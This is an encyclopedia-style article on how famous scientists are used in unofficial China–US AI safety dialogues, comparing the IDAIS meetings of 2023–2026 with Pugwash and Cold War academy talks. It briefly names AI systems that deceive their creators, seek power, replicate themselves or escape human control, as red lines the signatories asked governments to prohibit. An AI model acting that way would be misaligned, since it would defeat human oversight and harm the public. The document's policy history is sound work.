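# Eminent scientists in cross-border AI safety dialogues

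## Unofficial AI safety dialogues and the scientists they invite

In an unofficial AI safety dialogue, people from rival states, most often China and the United States, discuss how to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm, and nobody speaks for a government. The convenor is the person or organisation that calls the meeting, picks the participants and usually raises the money. A convenor has to attract participants from both sides, although no ministry has told them to come and some of their colleagues at home may resent their going. The convenor also has to get governments and AI companies to take notice of the result, though they have no obligation to. Convenors often try to solve both problems by inviting a few very famous scientists. The main example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of five meetings between October 2023 and April 2026.

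Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) write in *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers, that such meetings may leave participants more concerned about the risks and better able to understand them. The meetings may also lead to deeper cooperation, since a treaty or a global regulator would need agreement between countries whose relations are badly strained. The guide deals mainly with dialogues among participants from at least American and Chinese institutions, most of them technically trained, about catastrophes that AI systems might cause by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. These dialogues may create what political scientists call an epistemic community, a network of experts who share technical knowledge and policy aims and carry both into governments. Guest and colleagues thought that such networks had helped with nuclear arms control.

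Another, simpler reason to invite scientists is the "expertise-authority gap" that Xiao (2026) describes in both China and the United States in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Companies, universities and specialist safety groups hold much of the newest knowledge about AI risks, while governments have the power to make policy and manage crises. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wants regular channels between these experts and governments.

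### Why people stay away

Invitees have good reasons to decline. Outsiders may see a meeting between Americans and Chinese as improper contact with an adversary, which can hurt a participant's career or credibility, and officials may see it as an unauthorised attempt to influence foreign policy. Guest and colleagues listed both dangers, and added that employers worry a researcher who talks freely might give a rival useful hints about building more powerful systems. In September 2026, Xiao wrote that Chinese and American researchers had increasingly limited chances to meet directly. She asked for venues where they need not fear that attending will make later travel or academic exchange harder.

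Much of the guide's practical advice lowers these risks. It recommends that organisers seek non-partisan funding, meet somewhere fairly neutral such as Singapore or Switzerland, and consider inviting guests from third countries, so that the event looks less like a contest between two powers. It also recommends keeping speakers' identities confidential, usually under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

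Confidentiality makes it harder to get the meeting noticed, though. A secret guest list makes it easier for some people to attend, but it can make the dialogue less credible to outsiders. Guest and colleagues suggested announcing only some of the names as a compromise. The obvious choices are people outsiders already recognise, and a famous scientist late in a career probably has less to lose from the publicity than a junior colleague.

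An American laboratory may skip a costly precaution because it expects Chinese laboratories to skip it, and a Chinese laboratory may reason the same way. Publishing an account of the meeting can also weaken this excuse by showing each side that the other's experts worry about the same failure.

### Track 1, Track 1.5 and Track II

Diplomats classify international talks by who attends and in what capacity. Track 1 talks are official talks between governments, where delegates can commit the state they represent. In Track 2 talks, people who hold no government office or speak only for themselves discuss matters between states. In Track 1.5 talks, officials attend informally alongside outside experts, and can hear or raise ideas without their government taking a position on them.

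Track II participants may still have close professional contacts in government. Guest and colleagues expected participants from Chinese institutions to have more of these contacts, on average, than American participants. They pointed to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which develops leading AI models and receives funding from the central and municipal governments, and thought the United States arguably had no equivalent. The same imbalance existed at the Pugwash Conferences, the Cold War meetings of scientists on nuclear weapons, where Soviet participants had closer ties to their government than the Americans had to theirs.

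Guest and colleagues did not think this a reason to exclude anyone. But an American may hear a hint of official thinking in a remark that a Chinese professor meant as a personal opinion, and the professor may be less free to give a personal opinion at all. The guide therefore advises organisers to make sure participants understand the limits of each other's influence. Otherwise trust suffers when an institution later does the opposite of what its scientist recommended.

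### Kinds of scientific eminence

For convenors, an eminent scientist is one who is respected outside their own specialty. That respect can come from a major prize, membership of a national academy, or a founding role in the field, and each of these influences a different audience.

The Turing Award, named after the British mathematician Alan Turing, is the highest prize in computer science. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society based in New York, has given it yearly since 1966. Newspapers often call it the Nobel Prize of computing, which helps readers who have never heard of it recognize a winner's standing. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 award for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. Andrew Yao, a theorist born in Shanghai, won the 2000 award. A jury outside China chose him, so American readers need not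 wonder whether Chinese politics influenced the choice. The prize brings fame in China, but it does not by itself give the winner a rank in the state's own system.

Membership of a national academy gives scientists official standing in China. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Engineering both answer directly to the State Council, the country's cabinet. Their members are called *yuanshi*, usually translated as "academician", which the academies' charters define as the state's highest academic title in its field and a lifelong honour. Universities compete to employ academicians, and the government draws on them for advice. Gao Wen, an academician in engineering, directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, belongs to China's national strategic advisory committee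 on AI. Andrew Yao, who left Princeton for Tsinghua in 2004, is an academician of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

The American counterpart is a private honour. Congress chartered the National Academy of Sciences in 1863 to advise the government, and the National Academy of Engineering followed in 1964, but both are non-profit bodies outside the state whose existing members elect new ones. The academies write influential reports when agencies ask for them, but their members gain no official rank, and Americans rarely use the word "academician".

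Some scientists are eminent for a founding role in their field, which no jury or academy awards. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995, with Peter Norvig. Students in many countries have learned the subject from it, and some of them now advise ministers or run laboratories. This kind of reputation may mean a great deal to a minister's technical adviser even if it means little to a newspaper reader.

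A convenor cannot infer a scientist's views on AI risk from their eminence, and only some eminent scientists are worried. Bengio and Hinton have warned that AI could threaten humanity's survival, while LeCun, who shared their prize, has long dismissed the idea. When the heads of the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI called in late 2026 for slower development of the most advanced systems, Gao answered that "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals.

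### The official talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their governments' first dedicated talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, under President Joe Biden. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits that meeting with an agreement later in 2024 to keep nuclear weapons under human control, after which formal discussions of AI risks stopped. When Donald Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, thought talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but at the start of September Xiao noted that there had been no official conversation for more than two years. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that the first round had taken place that month as part of the trade negotiations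 (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). On 25 September, during Xi's state visit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and the next day China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which promise a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a further exchange, "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). On 20 November, Bessent said both leaders had accepted that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits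 Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI the same day, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) could report no content or timetable for them. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave 27 November as the date of the next round, but in December Free Press Journal still described the status of the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear.

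Economic officials run these talks. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade negotiations, chaired the September round. Scientists have no guaranteed seat, but part of the agenda needs technical answers. In a 10 November speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. An alert channel is of little use if the two governments disagree about what counts as an emergency. Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, urged them to align their definitions of an AI accident and decide which incidents they must report to each other.

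Experts could draft such definitions, and on some subjects they have begun. Xiao notes that IDAIS and a growing number of Track II dialogues already hold technical discussions on many of the issues in preventing criminals and terrorists from misusing AI. She concludes that the main obstacles are "less technical than political". If she is right, further agreement among scientists will not be enough to move the governments, and much of a famous scientist's value to a dialogue must come from the political influence of their reputation.

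### Two hoped-for benefits and two costs

A famous scientist who commits early to a dialogue might act as an anchor, attracting other participants, hosts and press. Invitees cannot easily judge an unfamiliar meeting, but they can see who has already accepted. Evidence for this effect would be a famous scientist committing first and others following, or press coverage that a similar meeting without laureates failed to get, though it is harder to know who would have come anyway.

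Eminent scientists might also provide political cover, protecting other participants from blame at home by taking part or giving their approval. A young American researcher whose university questions their participation can answer that a Turing laureate also took part. A Chinese researcher can point to the presence of an academician, which suggests that the authorities did not object. It is unclear how much this protects junior researchers, because officials who would never question an eminent scientist may still question them.

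One drawback of inviting eminent scientists is their distance from policymaking. Those known for their work on learning algorithms have seldom negotiated an inspection regime or steered a text through a ministry, and nobody at a Track II meeting can make commitments for a government. A sound proposal may fail because no one present knows which office could act on it. A Chinese academician with a seat on an advisory committee is probably closer to policymakers than an American professor is, so this drawback may affect the two sides unevenly.

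The remaining drawback is that outsiders may find it hard to interpret what the scientists sign. Some dialogues end in a consensus statement, which participants negotiate at the meeting and then sign. For an open letter, a few people write the text and circulate it for signature without a meeting. In a newspaper, both can appear as a short text with a list of famous names. If the text demands red lines, which are behaviours or capabilities of AI systems that the signatories say must never be permitted, a sceptical official has to judge whether Chinese and American experts settled a disagreement or whether celebrities signed what they already believed. The way convenors choose their guests gives some support to the sceptical reading. Guest and colleagues advised organisers to pick people who will engage constructively, for instance because they are keen to improve AI safety. This is sensible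 advice for a productive meeting, but it makes the guests' agreement less surprising and therefore weaker evidence of what scientists in general believe.

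## The Cold War precedent: Pugwash and the talks between academies

Organisers who build AI dialogues around laureates often point to the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, where scientists from both Cold War blocs began discussing nuclear weapons in 1957. Gardels credits Pugwash with influencing the main treaties on nuclear testing, the spread of nuclear weapons and missile defence in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an article presenting an IDAIS meeting in Venice. Historians who have worked in the archives claim much less influence for Pugwash. They also describe participants who were useful as much because of their jobs as because of their prizes.

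### Assembling the Russell–Einstein Manifesto

Pugwash grew out of an open letter. On 23 December 1954 the philosopher Bertrand Russell used a BBC radio talk to warn of the effects of nuclear war and suggest that neutral states appoint a scientific commission to study them. He soon preferred a declaration signed by a few eminent scientists of different nationalities. According to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, he thought the declaration could succeed only if its signatories differed in ideology, and he drafted it to be acceptable on both sides of the Iron Curtain. Western readers could have dismissed a text signed by communists as Soviet propaganda, and Moscow could have dismissed one signed only by Western liberals. Russell was also wary of being associated with the World Federation of Scientific Workers, a pro-Soviet body to which several sympathetic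 scientists belonged.

Albert Einstein agreed that the list needed political balance. He accepted the text in a letter dated 11 April 1955 and died a week later, before Russell had read it. Nine of the eleven signatories had won a Nobel Prize: Einstein, Max Born, Percy Bridgman, Cecil Powell and Hideki Yukawa in physics, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Linus Pauling in chemistry, Hermann Muller in medicine, and Russell in literature. The other two were Joseph Rotblat, a physicist in London who had left the American atomic bomb project for reasons of conscience, and Leopold Infeld, a Polish physicist who had once worked with Einstein.

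The signatories were less politically balanced than Russell wanted. Scientists in the Soviet Union and China refused to sign, according to History News Network. Joliot-Curie was a communist, but he was French. Infeld, one of the two signatories without a Nobel Prize, was the only one from a communist country. McMaster University's *Einstein's Approval of the Manifesto* calls Infeld's endorsement crucial for that reason.

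Russell presented the manifesto to a packed press conference in London on 9 July 1955. Einstein's death had made his signature a news story in itself, and his name increased the manifesto's immediate impact, according to McMaster University's account. The manifesto still had critics, including scientists who had declined Russell's invitation. Some of their colleagues objected to scientists taking any public political stand (Nickerson, 2013, *Taking a Stand*).

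### The first conference, July 1957

The manifesto called on scientists to "assemble in conference", and they did so two years later. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist, paid for the meeting and hosted it at his retreat in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. McMaster University counts 22 accredited participants: seven Americans, three Soviets, three Japanese, two Britons, two Canadians, and one each from Australia, Austria, China, France and Poland. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, count four Soviets among the 22, perhaps because they include someone who travelled with the delegation. The participants split into working groups on radiation hazards, the control of nuclear weapons and the social responsibility of scientists. They also elected a five-member Continuing Committee to organise further meetings, chaired by Russell, who had been too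 frail to travel to Pugwash.

That committee chose whom to invite, often on a personal recommendation from someone who had already attended. It could only propose participants from communist countries, whose governments decided who travelled. Those governments picked scientists they considered politically reliable, briefed them before each conference and debriefed them afterwards. The Soviet members of the committee, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn and later Aleksandr Topchiev, were academicians with direct links to the Kremlin. The presidium of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party supervised the Soviet group. China's participation also depended on politics. Its scientists stopped coming after 1960, as Beijing and Moscow fell out, and did not return until 1985.

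Eaton's funding became a problem for the Americans on the committee because he was friendly with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and publicly urged cooperation with Moscow. They cut their ties with him, although money was short and other American funders were wary of Pugwash. Historians have usually dismissed Eaton as naive. Zaidi, in *The Pugwash scientists' conferences, Cyrus Eaton and the clash of internationalisms, 1954–1961*, takes him more seriously and describes a contest between him and the scientists over who would shape the meetings. The scientists needed to look independent, and a patron with strong opinions made that harder, even when they agreed with him.

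### How ideas travelled from the meetings to governments

Western and Soviet participants had very different relationships with their governments. Rotblat and Eugene Rabinowitch, the American biophysicist who helped run the conferences, were political outsiders, and Washington in particular viewed the American group with suspicion. They could criticise their governments freely but had to rely on better-connected colleagues to reach anyone in office. Soviet academicians could reach their leaders far more easily but had far less freedom to disagree with them. Kraft and Sachse call this asymmetry a fault line in the organisation, but they also think it made Pugwash useful, because Western governments came to value the conferences as a way of hearing what people close to the Kremlin thought.

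Around the time of the 1960 Pugwash conference in Moscow, the American and British governments began to send their own people, or at least to take an interest in who went. Jerome Wiesner, an electrical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), attended the Moscow conference shortly before he became President John F. Kennedy's science adviser. Walt Rostow, who went with him, also joined Kennedy's staff. Other participants in these years included Henry Kissinger, then at Harvard, the physicist John Cockcroft, who had directed Britain's atomic research establishment, and Solly Zuckerman, chief scientific adviser to the British defence ministry.

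Many of the Americans already knew one another. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) lists the members of an arms control seminar that Harvard and MIT ran around 1960, including Wiesner, Rostow, Kissinger, the economist Thomas Schelling, the biochemist Paul Doty and McGeorge Bundy, who became Kennedy's national security adviser. Several had no training in natural science. Within about a year, many of the members were working for the government, so they did not have to persuade officials of their ideas from outside.

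The theory of epistemic communities, the expert networks that organisers of AI dialogues hope to create, describes this route. Peter Haas, who set it out in 1992, held that members of such a network share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want adopted. Leaders who face a technical problem often cannot tell which policy would serve their own interests, so they ask experts. If the experts agree, and some of them hold government posts, their description of the problem can become the government's.

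Emanuel Adler applied the theory to nuclear arms control in the same year. In his account, the community formed inside the United States, where strategists and scientists developed the idea that two enemies could both gain by limiting the weapons that made a first strike tempting. The Kennedy administration adopted the idea, and Soviet experts and officials then learned it from the Americans, partly at unofficial meetings. Adler called Pugwash a kind of "switchboard" for these contacts. This gives the conferences a real but secondary role, since they could help only if participants on both sides had something to say and someone to pass it on to.

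Kraft and Sachse doubt that Pugwash fits the theory of epistemic communities neatly. Participants liked to claim that science gave them a common language and let them set aside their national loyalties, but they postured along bloc lines at every conference, most of all during crises. The leaders of Pugwash knew that the claim was an ideal. It still helped bring scientists to the meetings and keep them there when relations were bad. At best, then, the meetings slowly produced an epistemic community across the blocs, which the organisers could not take for granted just because the participants were all physicists.

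Fame alone mattered less as Pugwash gained access to governments. Russell, Pauling and Leo Szilard, the physicist who had prompted Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb, were among the best-known people ever connected with Pugwash. Their names had drawn attention to the cause, but in the early 1960s the Continuing Committee wanted discretion and good relations with officials. It came to regard all three as troublesome, and each became less involved.

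### The evidence on the 1963 and 1972 treaties

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. McMaster University credits Pugwash with "a crucial role" in negotiating it. The clearest case of a Pugwash proposal reaching a head of government concerned underground tests. At the London conference in September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed placing sealed automatic seismic stations in each country to detect underground explosions without many foreign inspectors. That December, Khrushchev offered Kennedy a few such stations on Soviet territory. Negotiators could not agree on how many on-site inspections should accompany them, so the treaty left out the stations and permitted underground tests.

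Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor, also carried messages unofficially between Kennedy and Khrushchev from October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis, to August 1963. Andrei Sakharov, who had designed Soviet hydrogen bombs, recalled in his memoirs that in 1962, at a colleague's suggestion, he urged the minister in charge of the weapons programme to revive the idea of a partial test ban. This is only his own recollection, but if it is accurate, he influenced the treaty through his own ministry, without any international conference.

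The case that scientists influenced the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 is stronger, because they made the central argument years before the governments accepted it. The treaty limited the systems that each side could build to shoot down incoming missiles. *Arms Control Physics* (von Hippel, 1989) describes talks in 1964 at which American scientists told their Soviet counterparts that such defences would fail against a determined adversary and would set off a race between offence and defence. The Americans therefore proposed a treaty to limit these systems. Many Soviet listeners found this odd, since a defensive weapon seemed harmless. Premier Alexei Kosygin still rejected the American reasoning when President Lyndon Johnson's team put it to him in June 1967, five years before the Soviet Union signed the treaty.

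Soviet scientists later confirmed part of the story. In 1983, after President Ronald Reagan announced a new missile defence programme, a committee of Soviet scientists wrote to their American colleagues. The Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, who was involved in the exchange, summarises the letter in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* (2013). The Soviet scientists wrote that conversations with Americans in the late 1960s had persuaded leading Soviet physicists that missile defence would not work and would only speed up the arms race, and they asked whether the Americans now thought otherwise. The letter is good evidence that the conversations changed what leading Soviet scientists believed, but weaker evidence about the Politburo's views. The scientists also had a reason to flatter the Americans, whose help they wanted against Reagan's plan.

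Jeremy Stone, the American who had gone to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to argue for the treaty, was a mathematician with no major prize. He later ran the Federation of American Scientists, an arms control group founded by veterans of the bomb project. He understood American politics as well as the technical case. In April 1985 he argued to a Moscow audience that deep cuts in offensive weapons would destroy political support in Washington for missile defence, so the Soviets were wrong to refuse disarmament unless the United States gave up the defence programme.

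Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell University, has made the fullest case that such contacts mattered. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999) he used Russian archives to argue that transnational networks of scientists and physicians affected Soviet policy on arms control from Khrushchev to Gorbachev. In his account, Soviet leaders respected scientists and gave a few of them privileged access, while American scientists had to compete with many other groups for attention. A Soviet academician who was persuaded of an idea could therefore take it directly to the country's leaders. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy, became a close adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev after accompanying him on a trip to Britain in December 1984. Gorbachev suspended Soviet nuclear tests the following August. Evangelista does not present access as sufficient, and he also lists rough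 nuclear parity between the superpowers, the cost of the arms race and the Soviet memory of the Second World War, any of which might have pushed Moscow towards restraint without the scientists.

Pugwash's influence is easy to overstate. In the Soviet Academy's archive, Evangelista found a September 1972 draft report to the Academy's presidium on Pugwash's first fifteen years, among the papers of Mikhail Millionshchikov, the academician who led the Soviet Pugwash group. Evangelista reports that Millionshchikov traced six agreements to Pugwash proposals, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. The report is evidence only that Millionshchikov wanted the Academy to believe this. He was writing to the body that supervised his group, at a moment of success, and had every reason to claim some of the credit. It is easier to believe his more modest remark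 that the meetings brought together "people who know the problems well" and who could inform their governments unofficially.

The archives show who selected the Soviet, Chinese and Czechoslovak participants, what instructions the participants carried and how the conferences were run. They seldom show that a conversation at Pugwash changed a leader's mind. *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, a set of interviewer's notes from Russian Peace and Democracy, records Evangelista's early disappointment that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope. He later wrote, in a discussion published by H-Diplo, a forum for diplomatic historians, that he had learned "something of the impact" from the files of the Academy, the Party's Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry. The evidence is limited partly because Pugwash committee members preferred to settle sensitive business in person or by telephone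 and kept cursory minutes. Much of the government record also remains classified.

Historians have responded by distinguishing direct influence on a decision from indirect influence on the climate of opinion in which governments decide. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) think that Pugwash arguably had indirect influence and may have had direct influence. That is a fair reading of the evidence. On missile defence, there is good evidence that American arguments reached Soviet physicists, and it is plausible that they reached the Soviet leadership through them. The record does not support claims that Pugwash played a decisive role in the test ban.

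### The charge of serving Soviet propaganda

Many Western critics at the time thought the participants were dupes, and opponents called those from the West communist "stooges". The Soviet Union had sponsored peace campaigns since the late 1940s, so the word "peace" itself sounded suspect in Washington. Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee's internal security subcommittee investigated the meetings and produced a 139-page analysis, *Pugwash conferences* (1961), and a sequel three years later on Soviet attempts to influence them.

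The critics were right that Moscow regarded Pugwash as a way to advance its interests. Soviet delegates at the 1960 conference promoted the official line, and foreign scientists who were opinion leaders at home could return and report that they had found their hosts peaceful. It is much less clear whether this changed any Western policy in Moscow's favour. The Western leaders of Pugwash knew of Moscow's aims. They invited scientists from the political left and right, preferably including some with ties to the establishment, and constantly stressed their neutrality, but this did little to win over their critics.

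Sakharov made a more searching complaint from inside the Soviet Union, in letters to Pugwash in 1975 and 1982. By the second letter he was in internal exile for his political views. *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, a 2026 conference paper, interprets the letters as a critique of Soviet science diplomacy and of the limits of the dialogue itself. Few scientists knew as much about hydrogen bombs as Sakharov, and he was a full academician with a Nobel Peace Prize, but none of this got him into the talks once the state had turned against him. Soviet scientists, however eminent, reached foreign colleagues and their own leadership only while the state approved of them.

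### Talks between academies

The US National Academy of Sciences took a quieter approach. In 1980 it set up the Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC), which began regular meetings with a group from the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1981. The American academy had suspended its joint seminars with the Soviets in protest at Sakharov's exile, but it judged nuclear war too important not to discuss.

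At Pugwash, a self-selected committee invited individuals, who came as private persons. For CISAC's meetings, each academy appointed its own group, and the two groups met repeatedly, so members got to know the same counterparts over years. They usually issued no joint statement, and journalists had little to report. The American members informed officials in Washington before and after their trips, so their government could use what they learned. A laureate's name could still reassure an official that the group was serious, but nobody needed it to attract press coverage.

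The committee's members had worked on the subjects they discussed. Richard Garwin drew up the design of the first full-scale hydrogen device, which the United States tested in 1952, and later served on the president's science advisory committee. Wolfgang Panofsky, who chaired CISAC for years, had directed a major physics laboratory, advised several administrations and taken part in technical talks with the Soviets on detecting nuclear tests. Doty, the biochemist from the Harvard and MIT seminar, had led a small Soviet–American study group that grew out of Pugwash in the 1960s, so some of its people and contacts carried over to the academies' talks.

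CISAC's talks with the Chinese began in 1988. Its partner was the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control, which belongs to the Chinese People's Association for Peace and Disarmament rather than to an academy. The association calls itself non-governmental but works under the Communist Party's International Department. The group's members have included Hu Side, an academician and former head of the institution that designs China's nuclear warheads. Hu therefore knew the Chinese arsenal in detail, and his superiors had agreed to his talking with the Americans.

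In 2008 the two sides published a bilingual glossary of about a thousand nuclear security terms. Experts from both countries had found that they used words such as "deterrence" differently, and that literal translations misled both governments. Compiling the glossary took patience and knowledge of the subject, and fame would not have helped much. Its value is easier to check than that of the talks. Because CISAC keeps its talks private, its effect on policy is even harder to document than Pugwash's. Claims that quiet talks between academies work better therefore rest largely on participants' testimony.

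### Weapon builders with advisory posts

The Cold War scientists who could influence governments had usually built the weapons, or the machinery for making them, and held a post from which they could speak to a leader. George Kistiakowsky led the explosives work on the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos before he became President Dwight Eisenhower's science adviser. Lev Artsimovich had worked on separating uranium for the Soviet bomb and headed the country's fusion programme when he took part in the Pugwash discussions on missile defence. Because such people knew what their own side could do, their governments had reason to trust their technical judgement. Scientists on the other side could also assume that a message would reach someone in government.

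Few of today's AI laureates combine both. Their best-known work was open research, while private companies now build the most capable systems and know most about how they behave. A closer equivalent of Garwin would be a senior engineer at one of those companies who also advises the White House, but the company would have commercial and security reasons to keep that person away from Chinese counterparts. Chinese academicians such as Gao Wen may be closer to the old pattern.

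Evangelista asks whether scientists in China have the privileged access that Soviet academicians had, and whether Chinese leaders could carry out the scientists' recommendations against opposition from the rest of the security establishment. He adds that meetings of arms control scientists were special because contacts between Soviet and American citizens were rare. Americans and Chinese have had far more contact through trade, universities and research, so officials in either country have less reason to value what a scientist brings back from one more meeting.

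## The International Dialogues on AI Safety, 2023 to 2026

Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, professors in North America, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, professors in Beijing, convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety in October 2023. The four are still the public faces of the series, and all of them signed its latest statement, in London in April 2026. The Safe AI Forum, a small American non-profit, does most of the work of running the series.

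### The four founders

Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, teaches at the Université de Montréal and founded Mila, an AI research institute in the city. In 2003 he and his colleagues trained a neural network to predict the next word of a text from the words before it. Companies still begin training chatbots this way, on a much larger scale. Since November 2023 he has chaired an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, which governments commissioned at a summit that month.

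Yao is a theorist of computation and does not build AI systems. In 1982 he posed and solved the puzzle of how two millionaires can find out which of them is richer without either revealing his wealth. The puzzle helped start a branch of cryptography in which parties who distrust each other compute a joint answer while keeping their data secret. Rival states that wanted to check each other's AI systems would face a similar problem. In China, Yao is at least as famous for his teaching. According to a New York Times report, reposted as Portside's *Sunday Science*, his course at Tsinghua University produced the founders of many of the country's top technology companies.

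Russell, the textbook author, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. He has argued for years that a machine pursuing a fixed goal is dangerous if its designers specified the goal badly, and that machines should instead remain uncertain about what people want. Zhang is an engineer known largely for running organizations. He led Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing and was president of Baidu, the Chinese search company, before founding Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR).

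The two sides reflect where the founders work more than their nationality. Yao spent much of his career in the United States. Zhang's institute describes him as a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a category for scientists who are not Chinese citizens. None of the four founders made a career in government or worked on weapons, unlike the most useful participants in the Cold War talks. Zhang is the only one who has run a large company.

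### The Safe AI Forum and its first host

FAR.AI, an American non-profit that researches AI safety, organised and facilitated the first meeting. Its partners were CHAI and the Ditchley Foundation, according to its announcement, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who helped FAR.AI develop the event, later founded the Safe AI Forum, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*.

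Neither Fynn Heide nor Conor McGurk is an eminent scientist. Heide co-wrote the 2023 guide for organisers of such dialogues with two others. According to their FAR.AI staff profiles, Heide had researched Chinese technology policy at several consultancies and institutes, and McGurk had led a team of engineers at Meta working on data transparency and academic partnerships.

The forum began as a project under FAR.AI's legal and financial umbrella. One FAR.AI account dates the separation to the second half of 2024, but FAR.AI announced that the process was complete on 1 May 2025, in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). The two organisations remained close, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, joined the forum's board in a personal capacity.

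The forum says it takes no money from companies that develop AI. One of its funders is the Packard Foundation, a Californian charity. The foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the dialogues. Such a foundation is a less awkward patron than Cyrus Eaton was for Pugwash, because it has no public position on relations with Beijing.

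This arrangement splits the convenor's job. The four professors call the meetings and lend them their names, while the forum's staff find the money and do the preparation. In March 2026, a month before the London meeting, Heide led a delegation to Tsinghua to discuss AI safety with Yao and others, as Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports. (IIIS is the computer science institute that Yao heads.)

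### Five meetings

| Meeting | Date and place | Hosts | Subject | Main request | Session with officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 18–20 October 2023, Ditchley Park | FAR.AI, CHAI, Ditchley Foundation | Extreme risks from advanced AI | Register powerful models and shut down any that cross a red line | None reported |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024, Aman Summer Palace hotel | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI | Red lines | Prohibit systems that copy or improve themselves, seek power, deceive their makers, or enable mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks | Senior Chinese officials and company heads |
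| Venice | 5–8 September 2024, Casa dei Tre Oci | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | Enforcing the red lines | National safety authorities, an international body to link them, and proof of safety before release | Policymakers and former heads of state |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Deception and loss of human control | Mandatory safety assurance and red lines that outsiders can verify | Senior Chinese officials and company executives |
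| London | 17–19 April 2026, Royal Society | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Cyber and biological attacks that use AI | States should recognise a common threat and commit to preventing it | None reported |

**Oxford.** Sources disagree about when and where the first meeting took place. Tsinghua AIR, Zhang's institute, dates it to 18–20 October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, as does a citation in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. IDAIS gives 31 October, but the organisers published the statement that day, and their press release, CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), places the event "earlier this month". Gardels puts the meeting at Bletchley Park, probably confusing it with the British government's AI Safety Summit, which opened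 there on 1 November. The organisers had timed the statement for the eve of that summit.

The signatories wanted governments to require registration of every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies. They also asked for independent audits of developers and official monitoring of large data centres. If a system crossed a red line, which the statement did not define, its developer would have to shut down all copies immediately. The signatories said companies should spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and government agencies should fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion.

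Five months later, the participants met in Beijing and set out red lines for AI in a statement. The Beijing Academy of AI co-hosted the meeting, and its founding chairman and current chairman both signed. According to FAR.AI's account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the signatories wanted to rule out systems that replicate or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, enable people to build weapons of mass destruction, or conduct cyberattacks. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* quotes their warning of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes".

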